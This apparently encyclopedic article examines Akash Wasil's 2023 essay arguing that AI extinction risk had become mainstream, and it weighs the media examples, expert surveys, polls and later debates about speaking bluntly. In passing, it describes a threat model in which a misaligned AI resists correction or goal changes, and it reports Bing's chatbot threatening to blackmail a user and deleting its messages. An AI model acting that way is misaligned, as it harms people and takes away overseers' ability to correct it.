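# "The Overton Window widens": mainstream coverage of AI extinction risk after ChatGPT

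## The post and what it argued

*The Overton Window widens* is an essay that Akash Wasil posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 March 2023. Wasil wrote it for people who believe that AI could overpower humanity and are nervous about saying so in public. He argued that the belief no longer sounded as strange as they feared, because major news outlets were covering it and famous people and the heads of AI companies were voicing it. The argument takes up fewer than 400 words and is followed by a much longer appendix of articles, quotations and poll results, which Wasil compiled by searching for about an hour and asking around on Facebook and Slack. He also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, under the name Akash (2023).

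Before moving into AI policy, Wasil was in a doctoral programme at the University of Pennsylvania, where, according to his TechCongress biography, he worked on technology for mental health care. He began working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, in the same month the post appeared. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists him as a senior research associate at the Center for International Governance Innovation.

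### Who was nervous, and about what

LessWrong is a discussion site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Its regulars were writing about dangerous AI long before chatbots made the subject popular. Some of its readers also read the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to try to work out where money or a career will do the most good, and many of them have settled on reducing existential risk. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Besides AI, the usual examples are nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

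The argument for putting AI on that list is roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work a human can. AGI might be followed by superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Nobody has a dependable method of alignment, which is making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. A system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal, and a system much cleverer than its makers might succeed.

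A person can find every step of the argument plausible and still dread saying it at dinner, because it sounds like the plot of a film. LessWrong readers also had a theory that gave them reason to be careful. According to LessWrong's *Weirdness Points*, the ability to persuade people of odd ideas is a limited resource, so someone who pushes one odd idea and is otherwise respectable has a better chance than someone with dozens of unconventional beliefs and habits, who seems too eccentric to bother with. An effective altruist who already gave away a tenth of their income and ate no meat might well conclude that they couldn't also talk about AI extinction risk and be taken seriously. Some also worried about damaging the movement's credibility along with their own.

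### Overton's window and Wasil's

The term "Overton Window" comes from the work of Joseph Overton, who was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center, prospective donors in the mid-1990s kept asking him why they should pay for research when only politicians can pass laws. Overton answered that politicians can enact only the narrow range of ideas that public opinion allows, which he called the window of political possibilities. Colleagues renamed it after him when he died in a plane crash in 2003.

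Nathan Russell (2006), in the think tank's earliest published essay on the idea for general readers, asks them to picture a yardstick standing on end. Each mark is a possible policy on one issue. For schooling, the bottom is a complete government monopoly and the top is full parental choice. Only part of the stick, the window, is politically possible at any time. An official who backs a policy outside it risks losing the next election, so nearly all of them stay inside it, whatever they privately think best. In Michigan in the 1980s, no politician could seriously propose charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Over the following years the top edge of the window rose far enough to include them. The bottom edge rose too, and it became unwise to propose new restrictions on home schooling. Politicians seldom cause such shifts, and the Mackinac Center describes them as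 mostly followers, who wait for social norms to change slowly and then adjust.

Overton's window covers the policies an elected official can support without losing votes. Wasil uses the term for the beliefs that a private person, such as a student or researcher, can express without losing credibility. These beliefs aren't tied to a particular policy.

Others have stretched the term too. An executive of the Mackinac Center wrote in The Detroit News (2025) that the model had "jumped the curb" into cultural commentary, with examples including men's footwear and a hardcore band. Elsewhere, the think tank complains that people often use the phrase incorrectly. Its list of uses outside politics includes tech commenters who feel that the Overton window keeps them from raising concerns about AI, the same position as Wasil's nervous speaker.

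The looser usage is harmless as long as nobody mistakes a shift in one window for a shift in the other. A worry can become respectable while every remedy for it remains politically unacceptable. A senator could lose no votes by telling a reporter that AI might end the human race, yet still find it too risky to support a licensing scheme that the industry opposes. Regulation can also become acceptable while the worry about extinction does not, because there are plenty of other reasons to regulate AI, such as discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. One commenter under Wasil's post pointed to Ted Lieu, a congressman who had called for a federal agency to regulate AI, but added that they were not really aware of any US policymaker who had discussed existential risk.

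In May and June of 2023, Wasil held between 50 and 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers, which he later described to a LessWrong user called hath in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He had not known whether people would laugh at extinction as science fiction, but he mostly met curiosity and came away thinking that the Overton window was "extremely wide". However, the staffers who seemed worried were often just glad that somebody else was thinking about the problem, and had no plans to work on it themselves. About one office in ten was considering AI legislation, and he counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help a bill along. He also found that Congress passes very little legislation of any kind.

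Even the friendly reception is weaker evidence than it looks, for reasons Wasil gives himself. Staffers have to be polite to visitors. He also rarely led with the idea of humans losing control of AI and usually included it in a longer list of dangers, so he was not quite testing how staffers would react to the strange version of the belief. By the time of the conversation with hath, he had moved from his own sense of the window back to Overton's. He thought that caring about x-risk was no longer enough, and that what counted was which policies a person would stand up for.

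In Overton's model, ideas spread among the public first and officials accept them later, though this can take a very long time. The Detroit News article gives the example of drunk driving. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, and the campaign for tougher laws took decades. On that view, a change in what people can say about AI might eventually lead to a change in law, or it might not.

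### The situation in March 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. At first it seemed "little more than a toy", according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (April 2023). Within months it was one of the biggest technology stories in years, and on 14 March 2023, nine days before Wasil's post, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4.

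Prominent people had warned about the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that AI could end mankind, and Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Such remarks made headlines but were soon forgotten. An early reply to Wasil came from a co-author of an article on his list, who observed that Hawking, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been speaking out for close to a decade without changing the common understanding. The main change in the winter of 2022–23 was probably that any reporter or reader could open a chatbot and be impressed or unsettled by it, so people who had been warning about hypothetical machines could now point to a real one.

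People who already worried about AI extinction risk were also rethinking how loudly to voice that worry and what to ask for. In December 2022 the researcher Katja Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that trying to prevent dangerous machines from being built was a basic and obvious response that deserved at least some consideration. She felt the need to argue this even to readers who took the danger seriously. A month later Holden Karnofsky (2023) proposed communication as one way ordinary readers could help, in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. Wasil recommends Karnofsky's piece at the end of his own.

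### The argument, step by step

Wasil begins by saying he sometimes talks to people who fear that belief in AI extinction risk is weird, that it may look too strange for public discussion, and that nobody will take them seriously. He then asks how weird the belief really is and offers three observations.

The New York Times, CNBC, TIME and several other mainstream outlets have run articles about AI risk. Some of these quote people from the AI safety community, mention human extinction outright and call for government regulation. The post also lists people famous outside the field, under the label "Famous People Who My Mom Has Heard Of". Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking are in this group, and all three have spoken publicly about the risk. The last group is the leaders of the big AI companies, who have urged caution, expressed concern about the speed of progress, admitted that nobody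 understands how the systems work, warned of catastrophe and asked for regulation.

The company leaders are his strongest evidence. A nervous speaker can easily imagine a listener dismissing a newspaper column or a celebrity, but it is harder to call someone ignorant of the technology when the people building it share their worry. A cynic may still suspect those people of advertising how powerful their product is.

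Wasil concludes from this that mainstream news outlets, famous people and the leaders of AI companies are talking openly about AI x-risk. Up to this point his claims are factual and modest, namely that such articles and statements exist. Anyone can check them by opening the links and seeing whether each one is about extinction or something milder. He gives no figures on how common they are, or on how many articles about AI never raise the subject.

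He then says he is not claiming that things are in great shape or that the journalists, celebrities and executives have the problem under control. He is also not vouching for the quality or accuracy of everything they have said, or denying that talking about AI risk can still damage a reputation.

That last concession matters because Wasil's advice comes right after it. He writes that the next time readers wonder how odd they will look, they should remember that major outlets have profiled some of their beliefs and that people like Gates and Hawking have echoed some of their concerns. The advice is mild, since he never tells anyone to speak, only to update their estimate of the social risk. But readers can't test it by opening the links, because it also assumes that when prominent people voice a belief and keep their standing, the risk falls for everyone else. This is partly plausible, since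 a speaker who can mention a New York Times column is no longer a lone eccentric. Still, Gates risks less by sounding odd than a junior civil servant does, and a listener may forgive in a billionaire what they would hold against a job applicant. Testing the advice would require evidence of what happened to ordinary people who spoke up. Wasil's appendix has none, though his later meetings in Washington provide a little, with the weaknesses he admits.

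He ends with a forecast he calls "somewhat more speculative". He writes that short-term and long-term risks from AI are becoming more mainstream, and that this will probably continue "whether we want it to or not". He believes the Overton window is shifting and people already have more room to speak than they tend to think.

Shifting and widening are different in Overton's model, and the evidence from March 2023 fits widening better. Talk of extinction had become acceptable, but nobody was being penalized for dismissing it, whereas Michigan politicians would eventually have been penalized for attacking home schooling. Wasil's remark that the window is wider than it seems is a separate claim about people who are nervous about speaking out. He thinks their view of public opinion is out of date.

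The forecast's wording leaves some room for argument because Wasil sets no date and names no measure. He also groups short-term and long-term risks together, so many stories about racist chatbots would count in his favour even if extinction dropped out of the news. A fair test has to track discussion of extinction separately, and distinguish what people say from what politicians will back. The phrase "whether we want it to or not" also implies, though Wasil doesn't say so, that silence could not prevent a public debate. Some people had kept quiet because they feared that a clumsy debate would do more harm than none, but if he was right, their silence would only keep them out of it.

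## The examples it listed and how much they show

Wasil's appendix has eighteen entries: twelve articles, four statements from AI companies or their leaders, and two poll results. He quotes a few lines from most of them, and some of the quotes discuss extinction much more directly than others.

### What the entries claim

The opinion and explanatory pieces are the most forthright. In *This Changes Everything*, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein cites a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and either die out or permanently lose power. He finds this hard to fathom, and asks whether readers would work on a technology they thought had that chance of wiping out humanity. In TIME, Otto Barten, who runs a non-profit called the Existential Risk Observatory, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy explain why a self-improving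 AI would be hard to correct. Any change to its goal would endanger the goal it already has, so they expect it to resist. (Researchers later tested this article on readers.)

The other two explanatory pieces come from Vox. Wasil gives only the title of Kelsey Piper's, *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* Sigal Samuel lists AI alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but points out that nobody has built a catastrophic AI yet. She suggests the obvious remedy, to "not build the doom machine", and a milder one, to slow down on purpose.

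The news reports are mixed. TIME covered Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had threatened to blackmail, hack and ruin the philosophy professor Seth Lazar before deleting its messages. Connor Leahy, head of an AI safety start-up, told the magazine he wouldn't want something that clever, with motives nobody can read, loose on the internet. On NBC, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology asked viewers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it see a 10 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone. CNBC and the New York Post reported that Elon Musk had called AI one of the biggest risks to civilization and wanted a regulator like the ones for aircraft and medicine. TIME also profiled Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, who urged caution. The CNN article is about racist, sexist and creepy AI. Wasil admits that its focus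 is short-term but includes it for its argument that businesses can't regulate themselves.

Bill Gates published his essay *The Age of AI has begun* two days before Wasil's post. He writes that a machine could "possibly" decide that humans are a threat or stop caring about us, but he thinks the problem is "no more urgent today" than it was before the recent advances. He expects superintelligence eventually, in a decade or a century, and thinks the question of whether to prevent it will become more pressing. The last article is the BBC's report of Hawking's warning.

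Sam Altman appears twice among the company statements. Besides his 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity, Wasil quotes him as writing that year that it might not be possible to survive superhuman machine intelligence. In 2023, as head of OpenAI, he said more diplomatically that the company would be delighted if people who think the risks are fictitious turned out to be right, but would "operate as if these risks are existential". Hassabis advised against moving fast and breaking things, and compared some of his colleagues to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material. Anthropic wrote that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It added that the results could be catastrophic if a system pursued dangerous goals or made an innocent mistake when the stakes were high.

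### What an hour's search can show

Wasil searched only for AI safety ideas, so his search could not show how many articles ignored extinction or which columnists mentioned it only to mock it.

Some of the entries also show less than they seem to. Hawking's warning dates from 2014, as Wasil points out. Altman wrote his gloomiest lines months before he helped found OpenAI, when he wasn't leading an AI company, but in the body of the post Wasil uses one of them as his example of what "leaders of major AI labs" have said. The two Musk articles report the same appearance at a summit in Dubai. The CNN piece is about present harms, and Wasil's excerpts from Hassabis don't mention extinction. If we drop all these, and Gates as well, six or seven recent articles remain, depending on whether we count the one about a threatening chatbot.

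Six examples are enough to show that such articles exist. Gates may support that claim more than he seems to, because he discusses the danger soberly under his own name even though he doesn't find it urgent, and someone nervous about speaking up would want to know that.

The claim that the window was shifting also needs a comparison with an earlier time. The old entries count slightly against it, because someone who spent an hour on the same search in 2015 would have found Hawking, Altman and Musk, and might have announced a shift then.

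Who wrote the pieces also matters. Barten and Yampolskiy were already campaigning on the subject, and Piper and Samuel worked for Future Perfect, a Vox section inspired by effective altruism. Editors at large outlets were willing to publish them, which is evidence that the subject had become acceptable, but weaker evidence that ordinary reporters had started to take it seriously.

### Where the "10 percent" came from

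Klein's figure and the one in the aeroplane comparison both come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace, who later that year argued for considering a slowdown, led the survey. Her team wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded.

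For the main question about consequences, respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in a 2016 survey. Opinions varied widely, with 48% of respondents giving the worst outcome at least a 10% chance and 25% giving it no chance.

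Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that "extremely bad" seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two questions that named extinction. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other asked for the probability of the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. To keep the survey short, she put each question to a small random group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a rerun from October 2023, which widened the pool to six publication venues and received responses from 2,778 researchers. The rerun also added a version of the extinction question with a time limit.

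| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers, 2022 | Median (mean), 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median (mean), 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances | 149 | 5% (15.7%) | 1,321 | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% (20.5%) | 661 | 10% (19.4%) |
| Any future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% (14.4%) |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together, yet its median is twice as high. Grace called this weird and suggested that it might come from having asked different people. AI Impacts also suggests that people often find a specific story more likely than the vaguer statement that contains it. The 2023 results favour the second explanation, since the gap reappeared in much larger samples. The difference between the two means in 2023 is between two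 and three standard errors, which would seldom happen by chance.

The doubling is also less dramatic than it looks. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of those asked the first question gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% of those asked the second.

Klein quoted the second question accurately and in full. But his "10 percent" was the higher of two available medians and came from 162 people. He could just as well have written 5 percent, as headline writers did in January 2024 when the 2023 results came out, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Researchers' answers to the extinction questions had hardly changed since the survey Klein cited.

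The aeroplane comparison departs further from the survey. Most people who publish at these conferences aren't in the position of engineers who built a particular aeroplane. The day after Wasil's post, Harris and Raskin repeated the statistic in a New York Times article with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, where they described more than 700 academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Roughly that many people took the whole survey, and the invitations had gone to conference authors regardless of employer. The comparison to a crash that kills everyone also leaves out disempowerment, in which people might survive without any say over their future. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

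Grace gives fairly good evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines still gave a median estimate of 5%.

It is harder to know whether machine learning researchers can estimate such things well. Grace and her co-authors say they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and that the answers change with the wording of the questions. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare their results with other surveys. In a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences, the median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 study, AI experts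 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. Klein's number is therefore at the high end of the survey estimates.

Other researchers disagree about how worried the field is. Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". Grace objects that only 4% of the people contacted for that survey responded, compared with 15% for her own 2023 survey, though she is judging a rival's work.

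AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and says in its *FAQ* that it will publish the results soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, but support for a slowdown is clearly no longer unusual among researchers.

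The timing of journalists' attention may be the most useful thing about the AI Impacts survey for Wasil's argument. The median researcher had already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016, and the new results came out in August 2022. Yet of the ten notable citations AI Impacts lists, nine are press pieces from 2023, five of them in the New York Times. This isn't a proper count of coverage, but it suggests that the press had changed more than the experts had.

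The same list also shows that Wasil's examples are closely related. Samuel's Vox article cites the survey too, as does Klein's interview with Kelsey Piper. Several entries that looked like separate signs of concern came from a few people citing the same survey and talking to each other.

### The poll behind the two percentages

Both of Wasil's poll results come from Monmouth University, which telephoned 805 American adults between 26 and 30 January 2023. In one, 55% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% were opposed. Wasil reports this result in Monmouth's own words.

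The other result he cites is that 55% of the public said AI could eventually pose an existential threat. The pollsters had asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The 55% combines the 25% who were very worried with the 30% who were somewhat worried. This measures worry rather than belief, and a person may think extinction is possible without worrying about it. Wasil's wording closely follows *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a summary on the AI Impacts blog. Zach Stein-Perlman also worked on the 2022 survey, and Wasil thanks him for feedback on the post.

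Stein-Perlman's summary also gave the 2015 figure, 44%, which Wasil left out. Including it would have given the appendix its only comparison over time. Worry rose by eleven points, and the rise is probably real. The 2023 poll has a margin of error of 5.7 points, and even if the 2015 poll was equally imprecise, the margin on the difference would be about eight points.

The poll is weak evidence of when or why worry increased. The increase could have happened at any time in the nearly eight years between the two polls, and Monmouth finished its interviews before Bing's chatbot threatened users and before Klein's column appeared. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent AI developments rose from 12% to 35% between the polls, but they were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, which is some evidence against news coverage as the explanation. Opinion of AI in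 general had barely changed, with 41% expecting it to do more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015.

The age groups illustrate the gap between worrying about AI and wanting it regulated. Adults under 35 were the least worried about the human race, at 46%, but the most likely to want a regulator, at 76%. Among people aged 55 and over, 61% were worried, while just under half of everyone aged 35 and over wanted one. Younger people apparently wanted AI regulated mainly for reasons other than extinction.

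### Studies that compare coverage

Counting articles is one way to check whether the news itself changed. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose more than sixfold, from 132 articles to 842. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller. They also left out sites that require a subscription, including the New York Times, and their second period runs about ten weeks past Wasil's post.

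To find out what had changed besides the volume of coverage, the researchers used software that labels each sentence by the kind of situation it describes, such as a warning or a theft. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two of the researchers then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One counted AI as the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar.

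So the tone did become more alarmed, but fraud and other misuse accounted for much of the change. The rest came largely from mentions of unspecified "AI risks", which roughly doubled. The study's closest measure of Wasil's subject is its count of articles that mention AGI, which rose from 15 before ChatGPT to 100 after. AI coverage as a whole grew about as fast, so their share of it stayed at about 1.9%.

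Someone who read only AI news was no more likely than before to come across AGI, but an ordinary reader was several times more likely to. The figure for ordinary readers matters more to a nervous speaker who wonders whether a listener has ever heard of such a thing. In that case the study supports Wasil, though an article can mention AGI without mentioning extinction.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares AI news with other news. (This is Andrew Piper of McGill University, not Kelsey Piper of Vox.) It covers 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models judged the tone of each article and drew a moral from it. In North America, 33.1% of the articles about AI were negative, compared with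 12.8–14.7% in the other regions. However, 40.8% of the North American articles on other subjects were also negative, so on these figures coverage there was a little less negative about AI than about other subjects.

The comparison figure needs some caution, because the models' instructions, as printed in the paper, were to judge how a story portrays AI, which is an odd question for a story on another subject. The result still shows why a collection of worried articles is weak evidence unless it is compared with other news. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap between North America and the other regions in how often AI stories carried a cautionary moral shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.

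Neither team counted articles about extinction. Ryazanov and his colleagues measured danger of every sort, including arrests and thefts. Piper and Pearman's list of cautionary words includes privacy, fairness and transparency, so an article about a biased hiring program could count as just as cautionary as Klein's column about human extinction.

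## The replies, and whether speaking publicly helps

The people who replied to Wasil disagreed about whether it was good news that AI extinction risk was becoming a mainstream subject, and about what to do with the attention. Hardly anyone disputed that the shift was happening.

### Commenters who welcomed the shift

Otto Barten, who co-wrote the TIME article on uncontrollable AI, was glad, but he wrote in his comment on *The Overton Window widens* that the message was spreading nowhere near fast enough. He also thought that people who hoped for regulation had no robust proposals and that international coordination was lacking. Still, he saw a chance for many people to start working on the problem for the first time.

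Another commenter had noticed the change among entrepreneurs and investors, who tend to be optimistic about technology but were taking the danger seriously. Since Yudkowsky appeared on the podcast Bankless, they had been calling him simply "Eliezer". It seemed to help that he wants faster progress in nearly everything except AI and research that makes viruses more dangerous.

Geoffrey Miller pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that the public had for decades watched AI threaten humanity in films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, and had treated the threat as science fiction. He suspected that journalists who had ignored the films were now listening because billionaires and top scientists were saying similar things.

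Politicians lagged behind. The commenter who knew of no US policymaker to have discussed existential risk did find a senator, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who was alarmed about AI in general. Murphy had tweeted that ChatGPT taught itself advanced chemistry. When critics called this wrong or overblown, he replied that it was easy to shame policymakers over terminology, and that handing so many human functions to AI could still be disastrous.

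Someone else wondered whether the public would panic about AI, perhaps in 2024, as it had about Covid. Another reader replied that governments could at least try lockdowns, masks and vaccines against Covid, and asked, "What could they even do against AGI?" Barten's complaint about missing proposals reflects much the same worry. A frightened government without a plan might do nothing useful, or might adopt whatever plan was most readily available.

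### Commenters who didn't

One reader thought the widening was bad because people pay more attention to bad news than good news. This reader expected the public to hear about the danger, miss the progress on alignment, and end up gloomier than the facts warranted. The reader also thought that humanity would almost certainly align even superintelligence, and that there was room to develop AI faster.

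Some of the pushback was weak. One commenter declared that even a 1% chance of extinction must be treated as a certainty, and that no expert puts the chance lower. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty would justify almost any measure against almost any remote danger. And some experts do put the chance lower, since a quarter of respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave the worst outcome no chance at all.

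A second critic had liked AI safety when it meant research on alignment and on how AI systems work internally, but now it seemed to them to be turning into a movement against open-source software, competition and progress. They asked what would happen if the movement won, governments banned open-source models and OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI then stopped at GPT-4. China or a wartime military project might build AGI anyway. If neither did, humanity might cooperate so well that it froze its own technology indefinitely. The critic thought the decline of nuclear power was a rough precedent.

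The best answer to this came from another commenter, who wrote that alignment research was continuing at full speed, but that if it needs until 2042 to succeed and AGI arrives in 2037, the world is still destroyed. Good progress on alignment is therefore not enough unless it succeeds before AGI arrives. The optimist could accept that and still expect it to succeed with years to spare. The same commenter admitted that delaying AGI might be impossible, or too hard to be worth the attention. If delay is impossible, the argument is only a reason for despair. Even if delay is possible, the second critic's questions about who would enforce it still need answers.

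### How long the attention would last

About a week after Wasil's post, LessWrong users opened a thread called *Widening Overton Window* to discuss how to make the most of the sudden publicity. One user remembered the public conversation about Covid in early 2020 as fairly hopeful, with decent arguments and people slowly changing their minds in the right direction, before politics ruined it. To this user, talk about AI seemed to be at the same early stage. Another wanted organizations to use all their political and public relations resources immediately, while most people still didn't know what to think and before the 2024 election poisoned the debate.

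Others worried that a campaign to slow AI might become a mix of complaints about safety, ethics and privacy, and that the debate might then polarize into two camps, one wanting to slow down and the other to go ahead. That could make the teams building AI less willing to listen to safety researchers.

The case for hurrying depends on attention fading. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, asked the open thread's question again in July 2026, after a hack involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He thought the hack had blown the Overton window open and warned that the opening after ChatGPT's launch hadn't lasted. One person who agreed with him said the hack was the first AI development his mum had heard of, more than three years after Wasil listed famous people his own mum knew of.

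Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, worried in 2023 that the publicity had come too early. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty, although he couldn't rule out a shorter time. News coverage made the risk sound urgent. He asked readers to imagine a 2028 in which AI had brought many benefits and many ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, as would the politicians who had staked their reputations on it. Yet on his timeline the dangerous period would only just be starting, and the leaders whose help mattered most would be harder to convince a second time.

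He did not object to people speaking publicly, but he wanted them to say plainly that nobody knows when the danger will arrive and to explain that some decisions have to be made early anyway. He also advised against antagonizing researchers who work on AI's present harms, because they would probably look right in five years and because both groups wanted things like outside testing and legal liability.

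The main reply was that AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 even if the dangerous kind were decades off, so few people would think anyone had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and said it was plausible or even likely. A third participant disagreed with both of them, arguing that people would be enjoying useful and apparently harmless systems and would blame the "doomers" for slowing down something wonderful. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, which favours the reply so far. But people can tire of warnings even while AI impresses them, and by late 2026 some critics were treating talk of extinction as an old routine.

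### The case for saying it bluntly

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say exactly that, including to politicians. He reasons that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they are more likely to respond seriously to someone who treats extinction as an obvious and serious threat than to someone who mentions it with embarrassment.

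He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, namely that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that it could start within three years.

Soares also thinks that milder messages can backfire. Some of his friends helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised them to be far more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that a slightly tamer bill might have survived. Soares instead noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were describing AI regulation as a burden on an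 ordinary young industry. He finds this understandable, because people can tell when an argument is fishy, and someone who expected everybody to die would hardly ask for annual reports.

Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both theories. His newer evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky and was asking readers to pre-order. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Strangers reached through a friend of a friend were also surprisingly warm. But few of the celebrities they emailed cold replied, most AI workers and elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public.

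The endorsements are decent evidence that a respectable person can hear the blunt version without dismissing it, but much weaker evidence on whether bluntness helps pass laws. In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares recalled, while allowing for hindsight, that he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. Another participant argued that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may believe that many ways of stopping AI would make things worse, and so can't honestly say that it should simply stop.

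Another reason to speak up is that many listeners have never heard the argument. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, writes that most lay people and policymakers don't know about superintelligence or the extinction risk it poses. He thinks policy organizations fuss over respectability and the Overton window because they wrongly treat persuasion as their main problem. Alfour designed a lobbying plan for the campaign group ControlAI, so he has a stake in this view. If he is right, speakers who stay silent to protect their credibility may be withholding basic information.

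### Testing messages on readers

A commenter under Wasil's post suggested finding out which messages work. They loved the opening paragraph of the New York Times article by Harari, Harris and Raskin, which puts all of humanity on the doomed aeroplane, and proposed a competition to write more like it. They also quoted Peter Wildeford, who had pointed out that surveys, message tests and focus groups could be used instead of guessing. He disclosed that his company sells them. The opening paragraph misdescribed who had answered the AI Impacts survey, but a test that measured only persuasiveness might still have ranked it first.

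In April 2023, Barten's organization, the Existential Risk Observatory, recruited 350 American adults online and showed each of seven groups of 50 a different article or video about AI extinction risk. Before and after, participants ranked three events that might cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The items included the TIME article by Barten and Yampolskiy from Wasil's list and a far more drastic TIME article by Yudkowsky.

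| Item | Showed higher awareness of AI as a cause | Rise in mean estimated chance | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| TIME (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| TIME (Barten and Yampolskiy) | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
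| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

Every item raised the averages. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets work better, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. But the outlets also ran different material, and the CNBC, CNN and TIME items featured well-known people or professors, so trust may not explain the difference. The Fox video also raised the estimated chance of extinction about as much as The Economist did.

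Each group had 50 people, so The Economist's lead over CNN in the first column is a difference of two people. The two TIME articles offer only weak support for Soares's view. They raised concern equally, and although Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate by much more, a few very high answers can pull up the average in a group this small.

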